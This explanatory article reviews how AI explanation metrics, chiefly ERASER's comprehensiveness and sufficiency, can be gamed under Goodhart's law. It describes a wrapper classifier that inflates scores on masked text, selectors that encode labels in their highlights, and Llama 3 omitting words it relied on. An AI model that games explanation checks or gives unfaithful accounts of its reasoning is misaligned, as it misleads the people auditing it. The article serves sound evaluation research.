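# Why a single score misleads about the quality of AI explanations, and what evaluation on several dimensions requires

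## What an explanation score measures and how a proxy fails

Explainable AI is the branch of machine learning research that tries to account for what AI models do. In this field, an explanation is any account of why a model produced an output, or of what some internal part of the model represents. To tell good explanations from bad ones, researchers mostly rely on explanation metrics, which are procedures that turn an explanation into a score. The score is a proxy, a measurable quantity used in place of a quality that researchers can't measure directly.

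### Kinds of explanation

A classifier, a program that sorts texts into categories, might label the sentence "I like this movie" as positive. *Challenges in Explanation Quality Evaluation* (Schuff, Adel and colleagues, 2022) uses this sentence to show two common explanation formats. A feature attribution gives each word a number for its contribution to the label, perhaps 0.6 for "like" and 0.05 for "movie". Colouring the words, or the pixels of an image, by their numbers produces a heat map. A rationale is coarser and selects only part of the input, here the word "like".

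In question answering, a system can explain its answer by selecting whole sentences as supporting facts. Schuff and colleagues give the example of a question about the area of the desert around Ghanzi, a town in Botswana. One sentence of the explanation places the town in the Kalahari, and another gives the Kalahari's area as 900,000 square kilometres. Other explanations are free text. A model asked whether a man leaning over a pickup truck is touching a truck may answer yes and add that leaning over it implies touching it.

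Some explanations describe part of a network rather than a single output. For example, a researcher finds a unit that is active on certain texts and writes a description, such as "names of deserts".

### What people want from an explanation

Faithfulness is how accurately an explanation reflects what the model does, and plausibility is how convincing the explanation seems to a person. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, complained that many researchers conflate the two and that most don't say which one they are testing.

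Schuff and colleagues separate plausibility from faithfulness with a thought experiment. A film review can illustrate it. Classifier A relies on the word "superb", and the explanation highlights that word. If classifier B, which looks only at the review's length, replaces A and happens to give the same label, a reader will find the same explanation just as plausible. But the explanation is no longer faithful, because B does not use the word "superb".

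Any metric computed without running the model therefore gives the same value before and after the swap, so it can't measure faithfulness. Asking people doesn't help either, because, as Jacovi and Goldberg point out, anyone who could tell whether an explanation was faithful would already understand the model and wouldn't need the explanation. They give the example of a judge who reads a prediction that a defendant will reoffend and takes the attached explanation for the model's real reasoning. In that setting, an explanation that is convincing but wrong may be the worst kind.

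People also want to understand an explanation, and whether they can depends on who they are. Schuff and colleagues give the example of a perfect explanation in Spanish, which is useless to someone who reads only English. Similarly, a heat map that suits a developer may be hard for a customer to understand. The format can also mislead readers. Earlier experiments by Schuff's group found that irrelevant features such as word length distort what readers take from a heat map.

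Stability means that similar inputs with similar outputs get similar explanations. If changing "film" to "movie" leaves the prediction the same but moves the highlight from "superb" to "the", the explanation is unstable. Jacovi and Goldberg derive this requirement from an assumption about faithfulness, namely that a model makes similar decisions on similar inputs only if its reasoning is similar. Stability tests are better at finding failures than at proving stability, because proof would require checking a vast number of inputs. Text is also hard to test this way, because testers can't change a word by a tiny amount as they can a pixel.

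An explanation can also be judged by its usefulness, meaning whether a person does a task better with it than without it. Jacovi and Goldberg invent a system to show that an explanation can be useful without being faithful. When the model's answer is right, the system highlights random content words; when the answer is wrong, it highlights random punctuation marks. Users would soon learn to trust the nicer-looking highlights and would make better decisions, even though every highlight was false. The aid people prefer may also not be the one that helps them most. Schuff and colleagues cite an experiment by Buçinca and others in which people rated one of two decision aids as more helpful and trustworthy but performed significantly better with the other.

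### Two scores for highlighted words

Jacovi and Goldberg don't expect any explanation to be perfectly faithful, since an explanation simplifies the model and so loses something. They want faithfulness judged by degree, not as a yes or no. Two widely used measures of this degree for rationales come from *ERASER* (DeYoung, Jain and colleagues, 2019), a benchmark of seven text datasets in which people have marked the words or sentences that support each answer.

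Write m(x) for the classifier's confidence in its predicted label when it reads the whole text x. Write r for the rationale, and x \ r for the text with the rationale removed. Then:

comprehensiveness = m(x) − m(x \ r)

sufficiency = m(x) − m(r)

Suppose the review is "The plot drags, but the acting is superb and I loved it", and the classifier labels it positive with confidence 0.7. The rationale is "superb" and "loved". Without those two words, confidence drops to 0.4, so comprehensiveness is 0.7 − 0.4 = 0.3. Given only those two words, the classifier's confidence is 0.6, so sufficiency is 0.7 − 0.6 = 0.1.

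From here on, as in ERASER, higher comprehensiveness and lower sufficiency are better. The sufficiency score is easy to misread, because a rationale that comes closer to sufficing scores lower. Either score can be negative. Negative comprehensiveness means the classifier grew more confident after the supposedly important words were removed, which would be unexpected if they were the reason for its prediction. Negative sufficiency means the classifier was more confident with the rationale alone than with the full review.

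The same rationale can score poorly on comprehensiveness and well on sufficiency. Suppose "superb" and "loved" are each enough for the classifier to predict "positive", and the rationale contains only "superb". Deleting "superb" changes little because "loved" remains. Confidence might fall from 0.7 to 0.68, so comprehensiveness is only 0.02. With "superb" alone, confidence is 0.65, just 0.05 below the original, which is an excellent sufficiency score. The classifier did use "superb", so the low comprehensiveness reflects redundancy in the review more than a bad explanation.

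Highlighting everything is also a trivial way to do well, because sufficiency is then exactly zero and nothing remains to support the label. An evaluation therefore has to control the length of the rationale. For methods that score every word, DeYoung and colleagues either take as many top words as people highlight on average in that dataset, or remove the top 1%, 5%, 10%, 20% and 50% of words in turn and average the results.

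They used the averaged version on film reviews to compare three ways of scoring words, all applied to the same classifier. Attention uses the weights the network puts on words as it combines them. The gradient method measures how far the output moves when a word's internal representation shifts slightly. LIME fits a simple model to the classifier's answers on altered copies of the text. Random scores serve as a baseline.

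| Word scores from | Agreement with human highlights (higher is better) | Comprehensiveness (higher is better) | Sufficiency (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attention | 0.417 | 0.129 | 0.097 |
| Gradient | 0.385 | 0.142 | 0.112 |
| LIME | 0.280 | 0.187 | 0.093 |
| Random | 0.259 | 0.058 | 0.330 |

Attention agrees best with people, which is a sign of plausibility, but it ranks last of the three real methods on comprehensiveness, one of the two removal scores. LIME leads on both removal scores, though it agrees with people barely more than random scores do. Second place depends on which removal score is used. These rankings differed even before anyone had tried to optimize a method for a score.

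### Goodhart's law

An old remark about central banks describes what happens once people do try. In the early 1970s, several central banks began to use the money supply to guide policy, each choosing the monetary aggregate with the most stable past relationship to incomes and inflation. By 1975 many of those relationships had broken down, and the breakdown seemed worst for the aggregates the banks had targeted. The British economist Charles Goodhart recounted this in an encyclopedia entry, which a blog on central banking reposted as *Goodhart's law* (2018). At a Reserve Bank of Australia conference in Sydney in 1975, he offered as "Goodhart's Law" the observation that a statistical pattern "will tend to collapse" once the authorities use it to control something. He recalled it as a throwaway line, based on some limited observation and no deeper analysis. The anthropologist Marilyn Strathern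 gave the law its popular wording in 1997: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure."

That sentence covers several mechanisms. Manheim and Garrabrant (2018) distinguish four in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, and all four can undermine an explanation metric.

In the regressional variant, anyone who selects for an imperfect proxy selects partly for its noise. If someone tries fifty explanation methods on two hundred reviews and keeps the one with the highest comprehensiveness, some of its lead will be luck and will vanish on the next two hundred. Manheim and Garrabrant call this effect unavoidable. *Embedded Agency* (2019) treats it as the easiest variant to correct, because a statistician can discount high scores in advance. If noise accounts for half the variance in the scores, and everything is normally distributed, the best guess is that half the lead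 is real.

In the extremal variant, selecting for the proxy leads to extreme cases where its old relationship to the goal no longer holds. Deleting two words from a fifty-word review leaves something like a review, so a fall in the classifier's confidence probably means that the words mattered. If forty-five words are deleted, the remaining fragments are unlike anything in the classifier's training data, and confidence may fall just because the input is strange. Discounting for noise doesn't correct this error, because it appears only in extreme cases that nobody had examined.

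In the causal variant, a proxy correlates with quality, but intervening to raise the proxy doesn't raise quality. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) gives the example of answers whose length correlates with their quality because informative answers tend to be longer. Rewarding length makes the answers longer without making them better. Free-text explanations can have the same problem.

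The adversarial variant requires a second party with its own goals. *Reliance on Metrics is a Fundamental Challenge for AI* (Thomas and Uminsky, 2020) describes English hospitals that had a target for emergency waiting times. Some cancelled operations to move staff to the emergency room, and others put stretchers in hallways and counted them as beds. Official figures showed that 90% of patients were seen within four hours, but only 69% of patients in a survey reported this. Similarly, a developer may want a model to look as if it relies on respectable inputs. DeYoung and colleagues note that Pruthi and others had already shown how easy it is to train a model to produce misleading attention weights. The two removal scores can also be manipulated.

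### Thin tails and heavy tails

How much damage does selection do? El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, answer with a very simple model:

M = G + ξ

M is the measure, such as an explanation's comprehensiveness score; G is the goal, such as its real faithfulness; and ξ (the Greek letter xi) is the error, which covers everything else that affects the score. If someone keeps only the top-scoring fraction of candidates, does a higher score still go with higher quality among those that remain?

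How a proxy fails depends on the tail of its error, meaning how quickly errors become rarer as they get larger. Very large errors almost never occur with a thin tail, such as that of the normal distribution, but they are only uncommon with a heavy tail, such as that of a power law.

A candidate that clears a high bar usually had help from the error in its score, and a bad candidate needed more help than a good one. Whether the score still carries information about quality depends on how far the error typically exceeds the amount needed. With normal errors, this excess is smaller for candidates that needed more help, so good candidates land slightly higher and the score keeps some of its meaning. With exponential errors, the typical excess is the same for every candidate, so the score stops carrying information about quality. El-Mhamdi and Hoang call this weak Goodhart, where further selection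 is useless but harmless.

When errors follow a power law, the average overshoot grows with the error needed to clear the bar. If the probability density falls off as the error to the power −β, an explanation that needs an error of at least x, and gets one, overshoots the bar by x/(β − 2) on average. Let true quality run from 0 to 1, set the bar at a score of 3, and take β = 5. An explanation of quality 0.9 needs an error of 2.1. If it clears the bar, it overshoots by 0.7 on average, for an expected score of 3.7. An explanation of quality 0.1 needs an error of 2.9 and overshoots by about 0.97, for an expected score of 3.97. Among explanations that clear the bar, the worse one therefore has the higher expected score, an effect called strong Goodhart.

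How selective one can safely be with a score depends greatly on whether its errors are normal or follow a power law. Suppose the measure and the goal correlate at 0.99 over all candidates, far better than anyone could hope for from an explanation metric. With normal errors, by El-Mhamdi and Hoang's rough formula, one can select the top one in fifty billion before the measure stops tracking the goal. With power-law errors, the measure can start to fail as soon as one keeps fewer than the top 14%. For such errors, that limit is 49% at a correlation of 0.9, and selecting the top 1% safely requires a correlation of 0.99995. These figures are rules of thumb, and if quality itself has a heavier tail than the error, the problem disappears and top scores are excellent guides to quality.

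A negative correlation among the top scorers also doesn't mean that selection has done worse than chance. If quality lies between 0 and 1 and the errors are independent of it and follow a power law, average quality first rises as the selection threshold rises, then falls back towards that of a random pick. It can fall below that level only if the error depends on quality. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (Majka and El-Mhamdi, 2025) gives an example in which large errors go with low quality, and the strictest selection drives expected quality to its minimum. A lighter error tail makes quality fall faster in that example, so "heavy tails are bad" is only a first approximation. When quality and error are both normally distributed and quality varies more, dependence doesn't do this harm, and quality keeps rising even as the correlation weakens.

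It seems realistic to worry that a metric's error depends on the quality of the explanation. Removing a poor rationale may leave the strangest text, and a classifier's confidence is likely to swing most on strange text. It is hard to find out whether a given metric's errors follow this pattern. *Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025) argues that, for general-purpose AI, the tail of the error is as inaccessible as the goal itself, so nobody can locate in advance the point where optimisation becomes harmful. The same applies to explanations wherever the model's true reasoning is unknown.

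### Maximising, ranking and reporting

How worrying all this is depends on what people do with the score.

Maximising an explanation score is the most dangerous way to use it. When someone trains a model or tunes an explanation method to raise the score, the search may select a tiny fraction of millions of candidates, and any of the four variants of Goodhart's law can occur. Thomas and Uminsky relay a concern about "Goodharting" the explanation function itself, where an algorithm learns to give answers that people find appealing instead of accurate ones.

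Ranking methods by a score puts much less pressure on the score than maximising it does. Choosing the best of ten methods roughly means selecting the top 10%, and if errors are well behaved, the main risk is that the winner was partly lucky. If they aren't, even choosing the best of three is stricter than El-Mhamdi and Hoang's heavy-tail rule allows at a correlation of 0.9. Once a high rank becomes valuable, entrants also start to tune their methods for it, so ranking eventually leads to maximising the score.

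A score reported alone can mislead even when nobody has picked it selectively. A reader who knows only that a rationale has a comprehensiveness of 0.3 cannot tell whether it makes sense to a person, would hold up if the review were paraphrased, or helps anyone make a decision. Often the score has been picked selectively as well. *Why machines will still not rule the world* (2026) lists selective reporting among the ways a benchmark loses its validity, along with training on the test items and tuning to the preferences of raters. An author who computes a dozen metrics and prints the most flattering one is still maximising a score, over metrics instead of models, and explanation research offers plenty of metrics to choose from. DeYoung and colleagues chose not to favour any one of their metrics, and suggested that people view the ERASER leaderboard as a "results board".

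## Highlighted words: two attempts to maximise the same scores

When DeYoung and colleagues released ERASER in 2019, they offered its metrics as a starting point and wrote that the best way to measure faithfulness was an open question. Comprehensiveness and sufficiency became standard anyway, and two groups then tried to maximise both scores. In *The Solvability of Interpretability Evaluation Metrics*, Zhou and Shah (2022) searched for the highlights that score best on a given classifier. These highlights also did well on most other tests, and Zhou and Shah recommended using them. In *Goodhart's Law Applies to NLP's Explanation Benchmarks*, Hsia, Pruthi and colleagues (2023) reached near-perfect scores without improving any explanation, and concluded that the two scores are unfit as benchmarks. The groups disagree mostly because they allowed themselves to change different things.

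### A wrapper that recognises masked text

To compute either score, an evaluator runs the classifier on masked text, meaning text with some of its words taken out. Subtracting sufficiency from comprehensiveness gives a combined score, where higher is better:

comprehensiveness − sufficiency = [m(x) − m(x \ r)] − [m(x) − m(r)] = m(r) − m(x \ r)

The classifier's confidence on the full text, m(x), cancels, so the combined score is its confidence on the highlighted words alone minus its confidence on the text without them. Since confidence lies between 0 and 1, the combined score cannot exceed 1. The full text affects the score only by determining which label's confidence is used. Anyone who controls the classifier's answers to masked text can therefore control the combined score without changing any of its answers to ordinary text.

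Hsia and colleagues took advantage of this by training a second network, which they call a case detector, to recognise masked text. Masked text is easy to recognise because words are missing, as in "superb loved" (the highlights alone) and "The plot drags, but the acting is and I it" (the leftovers). The detector learns to tell whole texts from highlights and leftovers, and to guess which label the highlights or leftovers belong to. With two labels there are five cases: a whole review, the highlights of a positive review, the highlights of a negative one, the leftovers of a positive one and the leftovers of a negative one. They trained the detector on every original training text in all three forms.

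The wrapper puts the detector in front of the original classifier. If the input is a whole review, the original classifier labels it as usual. If the input is only the highlights of a positive review, the wrapper outputs "positive" with confidence 1. If the input is a positive review without its highlights, the wrapper outputs confidence 0 for "positive" and 1 for another label. For the film review in the previous section, the original confidence was 0.7 on the full text, 0.4 without the highlights and 0.6 on the highlights alone. The wrapper changes the last two numbers to 0 and 1. Comprehensiveness then rises from 0.3 to 0.7, sufficiency falls from 0.1 to −0.3, and the combined score rises from 0.2 to its maximum of 1.

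They tried this on five of ERASER's datasets, highlighting the top 10% of tokens (words or pieces of words) each time. The highlights came from attention, from LIME, from Integrated Gradients, which adds up gradients along a path from a blank input to the real one, and from a random picker. Hsia and colleagues reverse the sign of sufficiency so that higher is better. With the sign turned back to ERASER's convention, their results on film reviews, before and after wrapping, are:

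| Highlights from | Comprehensiveness (higher is better) | Sufficiency (lower is better) | Combined (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attention | 0.18 → 0.89 | 0.11 → 0.09 | 0.07 → 0.80 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.26 → 0.83 | 0.08 → 0.09 | 0.18 → 0.74 |
| LIME | 0.38 → 0.82 | 0.01 → 0.00 | 0.37 → 0.82 |
| Random | 0.01 → 0.65 | 0.06 → −0.12 | −0.05 → 0.77 |

The average combined score rose from 0.14 to 0.78 on film reviews, and from 0.05 to 0.88 on BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions about Wikipedia passages. Prediction quality did not change on either dataset. Nearly all the gain on film reviews came from comprehensiveness, because that score had more room to improve. The original classifier averaged 77.7% confidence on reviews without their highlights, far above the ideal of 0%, but it already averaged 85.8% on the highlights alone. The remaining shortfall from a perfect score comes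 mostly from the detector's errors. For LIME on BoolQ, where the detector was right 99.8% of the time, the combined score was 1.00.

The result for random highlights is the most damaging. Random selection doesn't use the classifier, so the highlights can't explain anything, yet after wrapping they score 0.77, about twice the score of unmodified LIME. The paper prints the same six figures for random highlights on BoolQ as on film reviews, which looks like a copying error. But the finding doesn't depend on those figures, because on MultiRC, a reading-comprehension dataset, wrapped random highlights score 0.47 and the best unmodified method scores 0.11.

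On a whole review, the wrapped classifier's network processes the same words and gives the same answer as before. The same highlights therefore describe it neither better nor worse, and their faithfulness score shouldn't rise from 0.07 to 0.80. The wrapped classifier is a different model, and deleting the highlighted words does destroy its confidence, but only on fragments that it would never receive in use.

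The claim that nothing else changes needs two small qualifications. First, LIME relies on altered copies of the text, so its highlights stay the same only if it keeps querying the classifier inside the wrapper directly. Second, the detector sometimes mistakes a whole text for a remnant, which on MultiRC lowered the classifier's F1 score, a measure of accuracy, from 71.4 to 70.3 in the worst case.

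### What classifiers do with text they never saw in training

Hsia and colleagues exploited this weakness deliberately, but it also distorts scores when nobody intends it to. Masked text is usually out-of-distribution, meaning unlike the inputs the model trained on. *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations* (Hase, Xie and Bansal, 2021) gives the example of a classifier that learns the sentiment of single words from a dictionary. An evaluator "removes" a word by replacing it with a special mask symbol. The classifier never saw that symbol in training, so its output for the symbol depends largely on accidents such as the random numbers that initialised the network. These accidents affect every word's importance score, although people expect an explanation to reflect what the model learned from data.

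How the evaluator removes words also matters. Hase and colleagues deleted random words from two sentence-classification datasets in five different ways and recorded how far accuracy fell. Substituting the mask symbol, or telling the network to ignore the position, usually did the least harm. In one comparison, setting the word's internal representation to zero cost 10 points more accuracy than the mask symbol did, with the same words gone. (Image tests face the same choice when they fill a removed patch with black or blur.)

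Their remedy is to train the classifier on masked text too. For each training text, they add a copy that keeps a random 5%, 10%, 20% or 50% of the words and has the same label. This lowered the classifier's accuracy by 0.7 points on average over six datasets, but raised its accuracy on masked text by up to 22.9 points. Explanation scores often got worse, however. One of their baselines tries random selections of words, limited to about a thousand runs of the model, and keeps the best-scoring one. After the retraining, its comprehensiveness on BoolQ fell from 56 points to 32 (Hase and colleagues multiply the scores by 100). Its sufficiency on SNLI, a dataset of sentence pairs, worsened from −2 to 15.

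Hase and colleagues conclude that the metrics are easier to optimise on unfamiliar text, because it is easier to find subsets of words that send the confidence to 0 or 1. Training the classifier on texts with words randomly removed may also lower comprehensiveness because the classifier learns to use whatever words are left. Removing the most important words should then reduce its confidence less, even if unfamiliarity had never been a problem. The experiment doesn't separate the two effects.

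*Faithfulness Measurable Masked Language Models* (2023) also trains on masked text and finds no loss of performance, though training takes roughly twice as long and was unstable on two tasks. Classifiers without this training did worse on fully masked input than a rule that always guesses the most common label. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) goes further by including such training in its definition of faithfulness, under which a test counts only if the model was trained on the kind of altered input that the test uses.

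Retraining has its own problems. ROAR (short for "remove and retrain"), an older test, deletes the highlighted parts from the whole dataset and trains a new model on what is left. Hsia and colleagues object that the new model is no longer the one people wanted explained. Retraining would not stop their wrapper either. Its detector works as long as masked text looks different from whole text, which is still true after the classifier has been trained on both.

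### An evaluator meant to catch coded explanations

Some systems have an explanation built into their design. One network, the selector, picks a few words, and a second network classifies the text from those words alone. If the two are trained together, the selector can learn to classify the text itself and encode the result in what it picks. Hsia and colleagues give the example of a selector that picks a full stop whenever the review is positive and a comma whenever it is negative. The second network would then classify every review correctly, but the highlights would give a reader no information about why a review was classified as positive or negative.

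*Have We Learned to Explain?* (Jethani, Sudarshan and colleagues, 2021) shows a real system doing this. L2X, an existing select-then-classify method, recognised handwritten digits with 96.0% accuracy from a single pixel per image. No single pixel contains that much information about a digit, so the position of the chosen pixel must have encoded the digit.

To detect such codes, they built EVAL-X, an evaluator network that takes no part in the selection. It trains on inputs in which each feature has an even chance of being hidden. Because the hiding is random, which features are visible reveals nothing about the label, and the evaluator learns to predict only from their values. They then give it the selected features. If its accuracy is far below the system's own, the selection was probably a code. On the single pixels that L2X selected, EVAL-X scored 11.4%, barely better than guessing among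 ten digits.

Hsia and colleagues also tried to maximise scores on this test. Their first method takes the classifier's prediction and highlights the words in the review that are most typical of that label, based on word counts in the training set. It uses no information about the classifier except the predicted label. With 10 tokens per review, EVAL-X reached 83.7% accuracy on these highlights, compared with 92.5% for the classifier. With 100 tokens, it reached 92.4%.

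Whether 83.7% passes depends on the threshold. Jethani and colleagues had described the warning sign only as a sharp decline, and Hsia and colleagues set it at a 10% drop. The 10-token result barely passes by that standard, and it varied by about five points between training runs of the evaluator. Highlights of one token (61.5%) and five tokens (77.6%) failed, so EVAL-X detected the shortest codes. Highlights of 20 or more tokens passed comfortably.

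Their second method attacks the evaluator directly. Anyone with a copy of the evaluator can search the review for a token that makes it output the desired label, and highlight that token. For the case without a copy, they trained four imitations of the evaluator and took a vote among them. The resulting highlights passed at 50 tokens or more.

Puli, Nguyen and Ranganath (2024), in *Explanations that reveal all through the definition of encoding*, responded in November 2024, eight months after Hsia and colleagues had published their final version. They first define the offence. An explanation encodes if a reader who knows that the method chose these words can predict the label better than a reader who knows only the words:

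P(label | these words, and the method chose them) ≠ P(label | these words)

They then prove that an explanation with the best possible EVAL-X score never encodes, as long as the evaluator has learned the true probabilities. The proof therefore doesn't rule out the attack on the evaluator's errors. It also doesn't cover cases where explanations have to be short, because they may then be unable to achieve the best possible score.

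Puli and colleagues show this with three coin flips, a, b and c. If c is heads, the label copies a nine times in ten; if c is tails, it copies b nine times in ten. Suppose an explanation may show only one flip. A coded explanation shows a when c is heads and b when c is tails, and so hides the flip that governs everything. The evaluator sees, for example, only the value of a. It gives the matching label a probability of 0.7, because a is decisive half the time and irrelevant the other half. But the method always shows the decisive flip, so the match occurs with probability 0.9. The score is the average log-probability of the true label, with values nearer zero being better:

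coded explanation: 0.9 ln 0.7 + 0.1 ln 0.3 ≈ −0.44

always show a: 0.7 ln 0.7 + 0.3 ln 0.3 ≈ −0.61

The coded explanation scores higher than the one that always shows *a*, even though nothing about how the latter was chosen is hidden. Puli and colleagues propose a replacement score, STRIPE-X, which subtracts a penalty for whatever the choice itself reveals. With a large enough penalty, every coded explanation ranks below every uncoded one. In practice, the penalty depends on another trained network, which can be wrong.

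Encoding can also arise when nobody is trying to maximise a score. Puli and colleagues gave Llama 3, Meta's language model, reviews such as "My day was resplendent and the movie was hollow", followed either by "That is it" or by an instruction to swap the adjectives. They asked it for the sentiment and all the words it had relied on. On more than 70% of the reviews, it listed only the adjective that applied to the film and left out the second sentence, even though that sentence determines which adjective applies. STRIPE-X flagged this as encoding.

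### Searching for the best-scoring highlights

Zhou and Shah used a publicly available sentiment classifier without changing it. They asked why anyone uses LIME or other rules of thumb if comprehensiveness and sufficiency really measure quality, since one could search directly for the explanation with the best score. They call a metric solvable if such a search is possible.

Their versions of the two scores remove or insert words one at a time, from most to least important, and average over all the steps. Only the order of the words matters, so an explanation is a ranking. Their test sentences average 19 words, which gives about 10¹⁷ possible rankings, far too many to check. But because the score is a sum over steps, a search can add it up as it ranks the words.

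Take the text "slow but superb", which the classifier calls positive with confidence 0.8. Suppose its confidence is 0.95 on "superb" alone, 0.5 on "but" and 0.2 on "slow", and that on pairs it is 0.95 for "but superb", 0.8 for "slow superb" and 0.25 for "slow but". A beam search that keeps the two best partial rankings at every stage runs as follows.

1. It tries each word in first place and computes the confidence on that word alone minus the confidence on the rest. "Superb" gets 0.95 − 0.25 = 0.70, "but" gets 0.5 − 0.8 = −0.30 and "slow" gets 0.2 − 0.95 = −0.75. The search drops "slow" and keeps the other two.
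2. It extends both with each remaining word. "Superb, but" adds 0.95 − 0.2 = 0.75, for a total of 1.45. "Superb, slow" adds 0.8 − 0.5 = 0.30, for a total of 1.00. Both rankings that start with "but" end up lower.
3. The last word has no choice of place, so the winner is "superb, but, slow".
4. It turns the ranks 3, 2, 1 into 1, 0, −1, because deleting "superb" lowers the confidence, deleting "but" leaves it alone and deleting "slow" raises it.

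Zhou and Shah kept the 100 best partial rankings at each stage. The search took 4.4 seconds per explanation, slightly less than LIME, and a version that keeps just one ranking beat LIME's score in under half a second. Their main results, along with a test described below, include SHAP, which shares out credit among words by a formula from game theory, and occlusion, which deletes each word separately and records the change:

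| Word ranking from | Comprehensiveness (higher is better) | Sufficiency (lower is better) | Combined (higher is better) | Planted words found (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beam search | 0.740 | 0.020 | 0.720 | 0.79 |
| LIME | 0.682 | 0.033 | 0.649 | 0.79 |
| SHAP | 0.612 | 0.034 | 0.578 | 0.77 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.525 | 0.044 | 0.481 | 0.62 |
| Occlusion | 0.509 | 0.040 | 0.469 | 0.72 |
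| Gradient | 0.327 | 0.108 | 0.218 | 0.65 |
| Random | 0.218 | 0.212 | 0.006 | 0.20 |

Zhou and Shah knew that Goodhart's law was the obvious objection, and tested for it in several ways. First they tried four metrics that the search had not optimised. The search had to remove the fewest words to flip the classifier's decision, 25.2% against 28.1% for LIME. It came third on how often deleting the single top word flips the decision, close behind occlusion and LIME, and third again on the correlation between a word's importance and the effect of deleting it. Random rankings scored best on the fourth metric, which Zhou and Shah traced to a flaw in the metric itself.

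Next they checked whether the search had exploited quirks of the classifier, such as a word that matters only in one unusual fragment. If it had, slightly shuffling the ranking should ruin its score. Under random shuffling, the search's lead shrank a little faster than the others' scores, but the search stayed ahead on comprehensiveness even after heavy shuffling.

In the last test, Zhou and Shah gave the training sentences random labels, so that the original text was useless for prediction, and then planted "excellent" or similar words for one label and "terrible" or similar words for the other. A classifier that does well on such data must rely on the planted words, and a good explanation should rank them at the top. They ran six variants, some of which inserted whole sentences or swapped small words such as "a" and "the" according to the label. The last column of the table shows the share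 of planted words that each method found, averaged over the six variants.

Zhou and Shah read these results as dispelling the worry about Goodhart's law. The averages suggest a slightly less favourable reading, because the search beat LIME by 0.071 on the score it optimised but only tied with it at finding the words that the classifier was known to use. The extra optimisation did no harm here, but it did not improve accuracy either. This resembles what El-Mhamdi and Hoang call weak Goodhart. However, the test covered only one classifier architecture on short sentences, and six variants are too few to rule out a small difference in either direction.

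Zhou and Shah generalise from solvability to a claim they call the duality of definition and evaluation. Every metric defines an explainer, which searches for the explanation that scores best on that metric. Every explainer also defines a metric, which scores other explanations by how close they come to that explainer's output. LIME, for example, would be the perfect explainer by the LIME metric. Some of these pairs already exist in the literature. Occlusion wins on two of the four extra metrics by construction, because those two score a word by the effect of deleting it, which is how occlusion defines importance.

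Zhou and Shah more or less admit that the mathematics is trivial, but it undermines a common kind of paper. Someone who proposes a new explainer and shows that it scores highest on comprehensiveness has mainly shown that the explainer resembles that metric. Other evidence is needed to show whether the metric is worth resembling. Zhou and Shah want evidence that an explanation makes a measurable difference to someone's work, such as finding a spurious correlation or auditing a model for fairness. They also note that recent studies cast doubt on whether current explanations help with any of these tasks.

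### What each optimiser was free to change

Zhou and Shah could change only the ranking of the words. Nobody had built the classifier with the test in mind, and it mostly reacted to fragments as one would hope, with its predictions becoming more positive when "superb" was included. A ranking therefore had to put influential words first to score well. The search could still have exploited the classifier's odd reactions to strange fragments, but it seems to have found little to exploit in sentences of about 19 words. ERASER's film reviews average 774 tokens, which leaves far more room for odd combinations, and Zhou and Shah did not run their checks on texts of that length.

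Hsia and colleagues kept the highlights the same and changed the model's outputs on masked text. The combined score is the difference between two of these outputs, so they controlled it directly and it was no longer tied to the highlights. This is adversarial Goodhart, one of Manheim and Garrabrant's four variants of Goodhart's law. Zhou and Shah's search mainly ran the milder risk that part of the winner's lead was due to noise.

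The two findings are therefore compatible. Comprehensiveness and sufficiency are acceptable guides for choosing among highlights if the classifier is fixed and nobody trained it to raise these scores. They aren't reliable for comparing classifiers when the people who built one of them had a reason to raise its score. No one would ship a wrapper like the one in the experiment, but training a classifier for higher explanation scores can raise them in the same way. The classifier may learn to rely more clearly on the highlighted words, or it may only learn to react more strongly to fragments, and the scores look alike in both cases.

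Using both scores does not protect against this, because both run the same classifier on masked text and one trick raises them together. The best ranking that Zhou and Shah found also led on each score separately. They took this as a sign that an explanation can be optimally comprehensive and sufficient at once, but one would equally expect this result if the two tests share a flaw. The four extra metrics add less support than four independent tests would, because they also delete or insert words and measure how the same classifier responds. A wrapper would probably raise several of them too.

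The planted words provide a different kind of evidence, because the experimenter knows the answer and the scoring uses neither the classifier's reactions to fragments nor the explainer. A wrapper that left the highlights unchanged would not raise the score on this test. However, the test works only on classifiers trained for the purpose, and it provides little direct evidence about one already in use.

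### The two scores in 2025 and 2026

Researchers still use both scores, often to compare explanations from different versions of a model, where the scores are least reliable. *Don't Go Breaking My LLM* (2026) uses them to judge how removing attention layers from large language models affects the faithfulness of LIME's and SHAP's explanations. It picks those two methods partly because they tend to do well on faithfulness tests, which is the circularity that Zhou and Shah warned about. *Hybrid Attribution Priors for Explainable and Robust Model Training* (2025) trains a classifier guided by word-importance scores, then reports comprehensiveness and sufficiency as signs of how well the explanations reflect its decisions. Both papers compare scores after changing the model, though neither is accused of gaming them.

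Such comparisons can mislead even when everyone is honest. *Normalized AOPC* (2024) constructs simple models for which the correct importance of every input is known, and finds that the two scores differ from model to model even for perfectly faithful explanations. A model that relies on few inputs gets better scores than one that relies on many, because removing its top input does more damage. A pruned model could therefore score higher or lower than the original even if its explanations were equally faithful.

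Other work has tried to repair the scores. *When Explainability Meets Privacy* (2025) reports the original scores alongside "soft" versions. The network represents each word as a list of numbers, and the soft versions blank out some of these numbers at random instead of deleting whole words. The chance that a number is kept equals the word's importance score for sufficiency, and one minus that score for comprehensiveness. This makes the input less strange, but *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information* (2026) argues that the soft scores compare explainers on unequal terms, because explainers that assign high importance to many words let more of the text through than those that concentrate it on a few. The paper's own version adjusts for the expected amount of information lost.

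Further difficulties make removal tests unreliable for large language models, according to *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026). A model may have learned an answer in training. If asked for the capital of France, it will answer Paris with or without the accompanying passage, so any highlights in the passage will look unfaithful. Removing words can also garble the text and trigger a refusal, which an evaluator may mistake for proof that the missing words were important.

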